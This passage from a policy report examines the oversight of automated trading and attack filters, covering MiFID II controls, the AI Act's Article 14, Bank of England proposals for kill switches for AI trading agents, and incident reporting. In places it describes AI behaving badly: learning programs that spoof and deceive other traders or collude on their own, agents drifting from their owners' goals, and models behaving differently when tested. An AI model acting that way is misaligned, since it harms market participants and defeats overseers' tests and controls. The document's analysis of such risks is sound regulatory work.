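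Herding is also visible only in the firms' combined orders. Suppose 20 firms each have a limit of 10,000 shares, and a false news report leads each firm's program to sell 8,000. Every order is within its limit, and 160,000 shares reach the market at once. The limits together cap the total at 200,000, but nobody chose that figure based on how much the market could absorb. A circuit breaker could pause the selling once the price had fallen far enough, but it would not show whether the firms were herding or reacting sensibly to real news.

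### Proving intent

Learned collusion also fits poorly with laws that depend on intent. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". To collude is to make a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say that their programs made none. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. The traders must earn more than they would by competing, and each must be able to gain briefly at the others' expense by departing from that behaviour.

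Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and the objection is strongest for the learning error, where the programs are not responding to each other. But the people on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. Competition law is closer to Brown's definition. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, so the law largely does not cover programs that reach the same result without either.

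Spoofing raises a similar problem within a single firm. The design of Navinder Singh Sarao's program was good evidence of his intent, but FMSB describes how a learning program could arrive at the same trick by itself. Its designers reward it for buying cheaply. It learns that prices fall when it places large sell orders, and that it can buy at the lower price and then cancel them. No one instructed it to deceive other traders, and its designers may not know that it does.

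A rule against such orders when they have a misleading effect would avoid the need to prove intent. The firm could also look for the pattern, since all the orders are its own, and FMSB recommends independent controls that do this. This kind of rule is harder to apply to collusion, because a firm that simply trades less has done nothing misleading.

FMSB says each learning program should have one named person responsible for its code and another for its use in the business. Regulators could then ask whether those people supervised it properly, much as they penalised Knight and Citigroup for poor controls without having to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market. To apply this to collusion, regulators would first have to decide what proper supervision involves. A firm can test its program against simulated rivals but not against its competitors' real programs, which are trade secrets.

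## European rules on algorithmic trading and on human oversight of AI

European Union law lets trading programs send orders that nobody has approved. The main law, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept its own version of the rules after leaving the EU. The EU's later AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. That class excludes trading and almost certainly excludes attack filters.

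### A new market-making program under MiFID II

MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading cover any program that determines at least one detail of an order, such as its price, size or timing. The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that the rules still apply when a trader approves each order, because the program has set the details. The rules do not apply if the program only suggests trades and a person then decides on the orders and places them by hand.

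Article 17(2) of the directive (reproduced on Britain's legislation website as *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its national regulator and the exchange's regulator. The regulator does not approve each new program, but it can ask at any time how a program works, what limits apply to it and how the firm tested it.

Delegated Regulation 2017/589 contains the detailed requirements. Article 7 requires the firm to test the program before launch, separately from its live systems. Under Article 5(4), the testing methods must ensure that the program does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and still works in a stressed market. Article 6 also requires the firm to check that the program reads the exchange's data correctly and interacts as intended with the software that matches buyers and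 sellers. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch.

Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before the launch on how many securities the program trades and on how many exchanges, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The regulation gives no figures, but its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) call for cautious limits and closer monitoring. The firm might start with two of the 20 shares, orders of up to €10,000 and a total position of up to €200,000.

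Once the program is live, Article 15 requires a price collar, a maximum order value, a maximum order size and a cap on the number of messages. ESMA confirms that these checks also apply to market makers' quotes, because other traders can accept a quote as soon as it reaches the exchange. Article 15(3) also requires a throttle. After a program has applied its strategy a set number of times, the throttle switches it off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. A throttle may not suit a program that updates its quotes all day, but ESMA lets a firm leave out a control that does not fit its strategy if it explains why in its yearly self-assessment.

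People approve individual orders only when a control has blocked an order that the firm still wants to send. Article 15(6) allows an exception for that trade, but the risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. Such requests should be rare, so the people who approve them are more likely to pay attention than the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings at once.

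Article 16 requires the program's trader and an independent risk function to monitor the program while it runs. The monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the people must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline.

Suppose a fault makes the program send 100 buy orders a second, each for €10,000, and other traders fill them all. Without a position limit, the program could buy €5 million of shares in the five seconds that an alert can take to reach staff. The €200,000 limit would stop it after 20 orders, or a fifth of a second. Staff would then use the alert mainly to find the fault.

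Article 12 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's open orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise staff might have to stop every program to stop one. Compliance staff need either direct access to the switch or constant contact with someone who has it. The firm must plan how to manage the positions that remain after a shutdown.

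After a substantial update, the program needs new testing and authorisation, and the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the live systems beforehand. Such a review might not have prevented Knight Capital's mistake, which happened during installation.

Under Article 9, the risk management function must assess the firm's programs and controls every year and write a report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. Article 10 adds stress tests at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. These tests show whether the systems can handle the load, but a program that quotes absurd prices could still pass.

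### The duty to keep quoting

Article 17(3) of MiFID II requires a firm that makes markets by algorithm to quote continuously for a specified part of the trading day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* sets the minimum at 50% of each day's continuous trading. A firm must sign an agreement with the exchange once it has quoted and traded in this way for at least half the day on half of the trading days in a month.

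The firm must post its bid and ask at the same time, and their sizes cannot differ by more than 50%. The spread between the two prices cannot exceed a maximum set by the exchange. This limit rules out stub quotes like those that filled orders at one cent in 2010.

The time requirement is much weaker. On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, a market maker can be absent for four hours and 15 minutes, five times as long as the London Stock Exchange's 90% rule allowed in 2012. A program that quoted from the opening until lunchtime could withdraw when a crash began in the afternoon and stay out until the close without breaching the minimum. Exchanges can ask for more in their agreements with market makers.

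Exceptional circumstances lift the duty altogether. For shares, Article 3 of the regulation on market making lists four kinds:

- extreme volatility that triggers trading halts or similar measures for most of the securities in that part of the exchange
- war, industrial action, civil unrest or cyber sabotage
- disorderly trading, with evidence such as delays in the exchange's systems or multiple mistaken orders
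- problems that prevent the firm from managing its risks prudently, such as a faulty data feed, a lack of capital or a ban on short selling that stops it from hedging

The list is exhaustive. It excludes scheduled news, such as a company's results, and a sudden fall in one share. The exchange must announce the first three kinds publicly, but it does not have to announce problems inside a firm, so the firm has to judge those for itself.

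One reason programs withdrew in 2010 was the suspicion that price moves reflected faulty data. That suspicion alone would not lift the duty to quote. However, a firm allowed to be absent for four hours would seldom need an exemption.

The Commission relies on rewards to keep market makers in a falling market. Exchanges that trade liquid shares, exchange-traded funds or certain related derivatives must offer incentives for quoting in stressed conditions, which include the restart after a volatility halt. A market maker that has met its minimum for the day can turn down the reward and stop quoting.

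### What supervisors found

In its 2025 review of ten firms that trade with their own money, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many firms applied the controls on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

The FCA also found that some firms simulated too narrow a range of market conditions in testing, and that some looked for market abuse mainly after trading instead of during testing. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations, and some did not understand well how the seller had developed them. The better firms tested new programs with small live trades and quickly added each new market crisis to their test data. Some also looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

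Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders effectively. A few people sometimes had to investigate many market abuse alerts. Some self-assessments skipped whole requirements, such as those on outsourced technology. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that the regulator used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, to make sure that two firms were fixing problems.

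The FCA based its findings on the firms' self-assessments and other documents, a data request and meetings. It does not describe testing any firm's controls with a deliberately faulty order, so its judgement that the controls were adequate is weaker evidence than a live test would be.

In 2024, EU supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls in response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which a mistaken sale by Citigroup had caused. Most firms had such controls, but their methods differed and were not always robust. ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 to make practice more consistent. The briefing is non-binding (ESMA, 2026), so firms can depart from it but not from the regulation behind it.

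Much of the advice would have helped at Citigroup. ESMA does not count a control as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. It recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. It also advises firms to apply their limits both to a large order and to the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into, and to check that the smaller orders do not add up to more than the original. Knight's router lacked this last check.

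The law firm Macfarlanes points out that neither MiFID II nor Delegated Regulation 2017/589 mentions AI. The FCA's review does not discuss it either. ESMA applies the existing articles to AI. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, so ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. It expects the yearly self-assessment to cover the use of AI. Firms should also consider AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits, even if a conventional program places the orders, because the signals often lead to trades with no human intervention.

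ESMA says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

The rules for exchanges may change first. ESMA has drafted a new version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which covers exchanges' own systems and controls. The 2017 version was still in force in September 2026.

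### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its setting.

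The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt some police, border and asylum uses from this requirement. For other high-risk systems, a human on the loop can be enough.

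### Whether Article 14 covers trading and attack filters

Annex III of the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, lists most high-risk uses, including biometrics, education, recruitment and law enforcement. The closest entries to trading are assessments of people's creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not on the list, though the list is reviewed annually.

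It is less clear whether Annex III covers network defence. The annex includes AI systems that serve as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, such as internet exchange points, cloud services and content delivery networks like Cloudflare's. An attack filter may or may not count as a safety component.

The EU amended the definition of that term in 2026. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A filter that protects the network behind an emergency phone line might qualify, because callers might not get through if it failed during an attack.

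However, recital 55 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding in itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, follow the recital. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft clearly separates safety components from cybersecurity components.

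The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on the draft, lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, because it protects the building and the people in it. A system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions is not high-risk, because it only alerts security staff and operates separately from the equipment that controls the grid.

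An ordinary DDoS filter is therefore outside Article 14. It is less clear whether Article 14 covers an AI agent that can isolate machines on a grid operator's network by itself, because a mistake could cut off equipment that keeps the supply stable. The agent's purpose would still be cybersecurity, so recital 55 appears to exclude it, but the Commission's example does not settle the point. The agent in the earlier example of the hospital records server would fall outside this part of Annex III because hospitals are not on its list of critical infrastructure.

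The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it may not cover a quoting program that follows a fixed formula or Cloudflare's dosd.

Even for systems on the list, Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from that August. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

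### Whether the gap matters

Lawmakers could close the gap by adding both uses to Annex III, but Article 14 would change little in practice.

| Ability under Article 14 | Market-making program | DDoS filter |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for faults | The trading rules already require it, with alerts within five seconds | Possible in a long attack, too slow in a 45-second one |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A new requirement | A new requirement |
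| Override or reverse an output | Staff can cancel an open order but usually not a completed trade | Staff can remove a filter but not recover the packets it dropped |
| Stop the system safely | The firm already needs a kill switch, but its inventory remains | Stopping the filter may let the attack in |

One reading of the gap is that specialised rules already cover the risks, and for runaway trading they largely do. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires limits that act before a person could, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mainly covers what people can do while a system is running. The limits also work regardless of how the program reaches its decisions. A €10,000 cap blocks a €1 million order whether it comes from a formula or a neural network.

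The trading rules hold a firm fully responsible for software it buys from another company, yet the FCA found that firms relied on sellers' tests. Article 14 of the AI Act would add design duties for the seller, which knows the software best.

The trading rules can also be read as assuming that firms can test a program's behaviour in advance. Article 5 requires a firm to ensure, before launch, that a program does not behave in unintended ways. ESMA likewise says that algorithms must be testable and controllable. A program that learns from every trade will differ somewhat from the version the firm tested.

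Suppose a program updates itself every night, and each update widens its average spread by 1%. The firm retests the program only if the spread changes by at least 5% from one day to the next. No single update reaches that threshold, so the firm never retests, even though the spread has doubled after 70 trading days. If the firm compared each version with the last one it had tested, the fifth update would trigger a new test.

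Firms can use learning programs and still comply with the rules if they keep the version that trades fixed. They train a copy separately, test it, have the designated person authorise it, and then replace the old version with it. The program therefore adapts more slowly, which is a disadvantage in a market that changes quickly. A firm that takes trading signals from another company's language model would also need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes, because that company may otherwise update the model without telling its customers.

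Even with the version fixed, a firm that tests its program in isolation would probably miss the kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues found, and so would an employee watching the program under Article 14. The second reading is therefore right that the trading rules have a weakness, but the AI Act would not correct it.

The first reading is much less convincing for attack filters. The NIS 2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires operators of critical digital infrastructure to manage the risks to their networks, but it has no equivalent of the trading rules' compulsory limits, five-second alerts or kill switch.

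## The Bank of England's proposals for AI trading agents

The European trading rules control each firm's programs separately, so they can miss harm that many firms' programs cause together. The Bank of England is studying this problem for AI agents. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, set out the Bank's thinking on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. Breeden proposed only to study whether markets need a kill switch for AI trading, although several news reports gave the impression that the Bank was planning one.

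### The argument of the speech

Breeden starts with the pace of AI progress. In 2019 the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and by 2024 about every four. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work, but Breeden warns that this could change quickly. The case for new safeguards rests on four claims.

The first risk is that agents may respond alike to the same triggers. If one headline leads many of them to sell, they could amplify swings in a market already under stress. The evidence that agents behave alike is mixed. Ross and colleagues found that more capable language models made more similar trading decisions, but the models in the Alpha Arena contests traded very differently from one another.

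Breeden also warns that agents' objectives may drift "from original goals or public policy objectives". These are separate problems. An agent that stops pursuing its owner's goals is faulty, and the owner has good reason to switch it off. But most trading programs were never given public policy objectives. A market maker's program that withdraws during a crash may be doing what its owner wants, in which case the owner has no reason to stop it.

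Breeden also says that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She applies this to both trading and payments, but it fits payments better. Shoppers have usually approved each purchase themselves, whereas an agent told to keep the fridge full would need general permission to spend. Trading rules already allow orders that nobody has approved, and the gap is mainly in testing agents that work out their own strategies.

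Finally, Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve everything an agent does. In electronic trading, this has been unrealistic for about two decades. Breeden concludes that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", but does not specify them.

### What Breeden proposed

Through the Project Logos simulations, the Bank is already studying which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Breeden said this work "can also explore" three further questions:

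- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough
- whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals
- whether the whole market needs a guardrail, comparable to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could restrict or halt trading when faulty AI models cause a meltdown

Breeden gave no design or timetable for a guardrail and did not say that the Bank had decided one was necessary. The published speech also does not propose slowing trading down.

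Some press coverage used firmer wording. The broadcaster CNA reported that the Bank had "signalled the need for bespoke AI regulation". Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* opens by saying that the Bank "is exploring the use of kill switches", although it gives the more cautious wording further down. An AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), says the Bank is "researching" them. The changes are small, but a reader could easily conclude that the Bank had chosen a kill switch and was working out how to build it.

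The guardrail in the speech is also for "faulty" models, but agents can herd without a fault. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, recognised that agents could drain deposits and investments faster even when each one works as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). A stop that waited for evidence of a fault would not help in that case.

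### How the Bank's position changed

The Bank has long preferred technology-neutral rules, which apply to a model or a trade whatever technology is behind it, as in its 2023 principles for how banks should manage their models. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, nevertheless warned about "deep trading agents" that might collude undetected or worsen volatility. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* reports his warning that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point and would keep monitoring, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

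In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". It asked them to run AI-specific stress tests.

Breeden rejected the criticism on 1 April in a letter to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests are valuable, but described AI scenarios that would feed into the Bank's wider testing instead of a separate test. She also wrote that the Bank was reviewing its technology-neutral approach and "whether further action or guardrails might be needed".

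The June speech was less of a change than CNA suggested, because the Bank had already raised the possibility of guardrails in April. The speech added the comparison with circuit breakers and kill switches, and the blunt statement that frameworks were not built for agents.

On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, also opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. CNA reports that the board called for tighter safeguards and described AI agents as a distinct challenge to human oversight. Business Quarter lists 12 practices, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. Individual institutions would carry these out, which could make each firm's agents safer but would not provide a way to stop all the agents in a market at once.

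Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board, published an article on 30 September that was reported under the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). Bailey called for "rigorous model testing" to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective" (quoted in Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). Bailey thought formal regulation might come later but was not the right place to start. The article concerns the most advanced AI models in general, especially those that improve themselves, so it is not a proposal to halt AI trading.

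Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that in November Hall repeated the warning about collusion and volatility and added that agents could threaten liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

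A survey by the Bank and the FCA supports the view that use is limited. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered firms across financial services, so the figures do not show how many agents trade.

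### How a stop for AI agents could work

Software would have to trigger the stop under a rule that people had set beforehand, because a person would need at least 16 seconds to respond, even if already watching the right screen. People could then decide when to lift the stop. A firm can halt its own agent quickly, but it cannot see what other firms' agents are doing, and an exchange sees only the orders sent to it. A regulator could combine data from several exchanges, but in Britain the FCA supervises the exchanges, so the Bank could not run such a system alone.

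Choosing the signal that triggers a stop is harder. Circuit breakers already respond to falling prices, whoever causes the fall. A stop aimed at AI agents would require evidence that the agents were responsible, such as their share of the selling or unusually similar orders. Both could also increase when agents respond sensibly to real bad news.

Even a very accurate detector could cause frequent unnecessary stops. Suppose it checks the market once a minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. On an exchange that opens for eight and a half hours a day, 250 days a year, it would make 127,500 checks a year and halt the agents by mistake about 13 times.

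The exchange would also have to know which orders came from AI agents. European rules require a firm to know which program is responsible for each order, but a program's name does not show whether it uses AI. Many programs would be hard to classify. In the currency dealer's system that FMSB describes, language models produce trading signals and other software sets the prices. If such a system counts as an AI agent, the stop could shut down a large part of the market. If it does not, the stop would miss orders that AI had prompted. Firms would also have a reason to label their programs as conventional, so they could keep trading when competitors had to stop.

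The FCA plans to work with industry on a framework covering agents' identity and the authority their users give them. The Legal 500 describes the framework mainly in connection with agents that act for customers. A useful identity label for trading agents would also include the underlying model and its version, so that an exchange could stop one faulty model and leave the rest running. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, similarly argues that organisations should be able to revoke one agent's access to a specific system, because shutting down everything could do more damage than the incident.

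A stop would cancel an agent's orders but leave its positions open. Suppose an agent buys £50 million of British shares and starts to hedge against a fall in their price by selling share index futures on a foreign exchange. If the stop takes effect when the agent has sold only £20 million of futures, £30 million of the shares are left unhedged, and a 5% fall in the market would cost the firm £1.5 million.

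A complete hedge can also leave the firm short of cash. If the agent had sold all £50 million of futures and prices then rose 5%, the firm would owe £2.5 million in cash on the futures. Its shares would have gained the same amount, but it could not sell them to raise the money.

The rules could let stopped agents send orders that reduce their risk, as some firms' kill switches do. However, the futures exchange sees only one side of the hedge, so the remaining £30 million of sales would look like a new bet on a fall. A market maker that has bought shares as prices fell reduces its risk by selling, so this exception would block its bids and let its sales through.

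### A stop that removes the buyers

Suppose AI agents do most of the market making in a share, which they do not today. The share trades at £10.00. At each penny below that price, AI market makers bid for 8,000 shares and other buyers bid for 2,000. Faulty AI programs at a few investment funds are about to sell 300,000 shares, and ordinary investors who need cash are about to sell 200,000.

The table assumes that a stop takes effect before the faulty programs sell anything, that everyone else sells regardless of price, and that the remaining bids stay in place.

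| Response | Shares sold | Bids at each penny | Last price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 500,000 | 10,000 | £9.50 | 5% |
| Stop every AI agent | 200,000 | 2,000 | £9.00 | 10% |
| Stop only the faulty programs | 200,000 | 10,000 | £9.80 | 2% |

Stopping every AI agent doubles the fall, even though it blocks all the faulty sales, because the agents account for 60% of the sales but 80% of the bids. Under these assumptions, a general stop reduces the fall only if agents make up a larger share of the sales than of the bids.

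A stop would instead reduce the fall if the AI market makers had already withdrawn, as many programs did in the flash crash of 2010. There would then be bids for only 2,000 shares at each penny, so selling the 500,000 shares without a stop would push the price down 25%, to £7.50. A stop would limit the fall to 10%. Any trigger should therefore take account of the agents' share of both the selling and the remaining buying.

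Halting trading for everyone avoids this imbalance because it blocks buyers and sellers alike. It also gives staff time to find the faulty programs. Circuit breakers already halt trading this way, though with mixed results.

### Public objectives inside the agents

Another option is to change what agents try to achieve. With reinforcement learning, a firm could add a public goal to the reward:

reward = profit − penalty for risk + credit for supporting the market

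Suppose a market maker's agent expects to lose £20,000 if it keeps bidding through a crash and nothing if it withdraws. If its software adds a notional credit of £25,000 for staying, the agent keeps bidding, but the firm still loses £20,000. A firm that was the only one to adopt this goal would lose money to its competitors, so regulators would have to require it of every firm or pay for it, as European exchanges do when they reward firms for quoting in stressed markets.

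The goal is also hard to define. An agent that is rewarded for not selling into a falling market would hold back even when a company had admitted to fraud and its share price should fall. If the agent managed other people's savings, the savers would bear the loss. A rule that applied to every agent could even cause herding. If all agents had to stop selling once prices had fallen 5%, each would have a reason to sell at 4%.

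Language models add a further difficulty because their goals come from training and instructions, and firms have no single reward to adjust once the model is in use. Regulators would have to test whether the agent kept to its public goal under stress, but Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. In an April letter, Breeden wrote of exploring "how" agents' objectives should take account of public policy, but by June the question was "whether" they could.

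### Central-bank support that activates automatically

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has proposed with Andreas Uthemann that central banks announce rules in advance under which lending or purchases would begin automatically once market stress passed a set level. Central banks usually decide case by case. When British government bond prices collapsed in September 2022, the Bank of England stepped in after five days. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could make a crisis move too fast for case-by-case decisions.

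Suppose a bond normally trades at £100 and the central bank promises to buy up to 20 million of them at £95. A program that takes this promise into account has less reason to rush to sell at £96 in case the price falls to £80. If enough programs hold off selling, the panic never starts and the central bank spends nothing.

If the central bank has to keep its promise and buy the bonds, its gain or loss depends on why the price fell. If the cause was panic, the price returns to £100 and the central bank gains £100 million. If bad news has reduced the bond's value to £85, the central bank loses £200 million, and the sellers have passed that loss to the public. The central bank could take less risk by lending £80 against each bond instead of buying it. But traders who count on support may still borrow more than they otherwise would, which makes a crisis more likely.

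Both alternatives are meant to keep buyers in the market, whereas stopping AI agents may remove buyers. Automatic support is easier to apply because nobody has to identify which orders come from AI or inspect an agent's goals. However, it does not stop a faulty program, which could keep selling to the central bank until the support ran out, so firms would still need their own limits and kill switches. Central banks also rarely buy shares, so this kind of support suits bond markets better than stock markets, where the 2010 crash happened.

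### The case for technology-neutral rules

With neutral rules, such as limits on order size, regulators do not have to decide what counts as AI, and firms gain nothing by relabelling their programs. Such rules also last longer. According to Breeden, generative AI mainly produced content on request at the start of the decade, developers were training models to reason by late 2024, and agents can now carry out whole sequences of actions. A rule written for any one of these stages might have needed rewriting within a few years.

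British regulators think they can still do more with their existing rules. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers, and he did not ask for new ones over AI. Industry takes a similar view. According to Breeden's letter, many respondents to the Bank and the FCA's 2022 consultation on AI saw no regulatory barriers to adopting it safely. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, so their view counts for less than the regulators'.

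The main weakness of the current rules is that they apply to one firm at a time. This weakness is not specific to AI, since the programs that withdrew together in 2010 followed fixed rules. A measure against harmful group behaviour could apply to all trading programs, as circuit breakers do.

Dependence on a shared AI model may be an exception. Britain has a regime for critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud providers into this regime by the end of 2026. By April the government had not designated any supplier. The letter describes the risk as an AI service that fails or suffers disruption, which does not cover a model that works normally but leads 50 firms to sell at the same moment. To anticipate that risk, regulators would need to know which firms rely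 on which model, and for which decisions.

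## Incident reporting and review after the event

Many of the limits and automatic stops now in use came from reviews of earlier failures. But a review can start only when somebody reports the failure, and it needs records of what the machines did.

### The records a reviewer needs

A reviewer first has to work out the sequence of events, which requires synchronised clocks. The reviewer also needs a complete record of the trading orders, including those never executed, or of the network filter rules, as well as the exact version of the program that was running. A company may prefer to keep this material private, so someone must have the legal power to demand it.

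Share trading has the most detailed records. In 2010 no single database showed orders across all US exchanges, and regulators took nearly five months to publish their full report on the flash crash. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build such a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, and brokers began sending it data in 2020. It records each order for shares or options from when a broker receives it, through every change and transfer to another firm, until it trades or is cancelled. Regulators can use these records to reconstruct a crash but not to stop one, because brokers have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to send them.

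The audit trail's rules require brokers' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, and exchanges' clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). Suppose one broker's program sells, and another's sells 60 milliseconds later. If the first broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and the second's is 50 milliseconds slow, the records show the second sale 40 milliseconds before the first. A reviewer could then blame the wrong program for starting a fall in prices.

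The EU's 2018 rules allowed clock errors of up to 100 microseconds for the fastest firms and a millisecond for most other electronic trading, so the clocks of two of the fastest firms could differ by up to 200 microseconds. That is at least 20 times the usual winning margin in the London races that Aquilina and colleagues studied, so reviewers can tell who won only from the exchange's own log.

EU order records identify the algorithm that decided on each trade, but an identifier doesn't preserve the program. If the program learns, the reviewer needs a copy of its trained values from the day of the incident and the data it received, because the code alone will not reproduce its decisions.

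Records of attack filtering are much less standardised. Cloudflare's dosd rules expire after an attack. A reviewer checking a suspected false positive would need the rule's wording, the threshold it passed, the times it was active and a sample of the packets it dropped. EU law does not specify how long an expired rule must be kept or how precise its timestamps must be.

Privacy is a better reason than storage space to limit which rules and packet samples are kept, because some of the packets would come from real users. If each of the 18.2 million attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2026 produced one rule, and each rule with its packet sample took up 12 kilobytes, the whole quarter would need about 218 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

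### Quick accounts and complete ones

Companies usually publish first, and regulators publish in more detail later.

| Failure | Time to publication | Author | What the review left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Nearly five months | Two regulators | Sarao's spoofing, which became public in 2015 |
| Knight, 2012 | More than 14 months | SEC | Whether other brokers had the same weakness |
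| CenturyLink, 2020 | Days | The company | Why its routers kept announcing withdrawn routes |
| Azure, 2024 | A day for the first statement, longer for the full review | The company | Whether its internal records support the account |

CenturyLink's explanation did not satisfy other network engineers, and nobody outside the company could determine what had happened. *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues* (Lewis, 2020), a message to a mailing list for network operators, quotes the engineer Warren Kumari, who called the explanation "incomplete / unclear". Kumari accepted that a bad filter rule had started the outage, but said the explanation did not account for the routes that stayed up or the repeated waves of updates. Lewis replied that CenturyLink's own staff might not fully understand what had happened, because the faulty rule could have triggered further bugs in the routers.

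Microsoft publishes incident reviews in stages, usually a preliminary one within three days and a final one within two weeks. The Stack based its headline on the company's mistaken first statement about the 2024 outage, so readers who stopped there would have learned the wrong lesson. Customers need some explanation at once, so staged reviews still seem the best compromise, provided the company corrects its mistakes as prominently as it made them.

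The SEC's order on Knight came too late to help other brokers in the months after the event, but it contains details that a company would be unlikely to volunteer, such as the 97 unread emails. Those details make it more useful to another firm's engineers than CenturyLink's statement.

### One outage under DORA and NIS 2

Two EU laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, and NIS 2 covers other essential services, including content delivery networks.

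*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which sets DORA's reporting deadlines, requires a financial firm to send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The firm must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

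NIS 2, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, both counted from when the operator becomes aware of a significant incident. The final report is due within a month of that notification. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or damage to other people or organisations.

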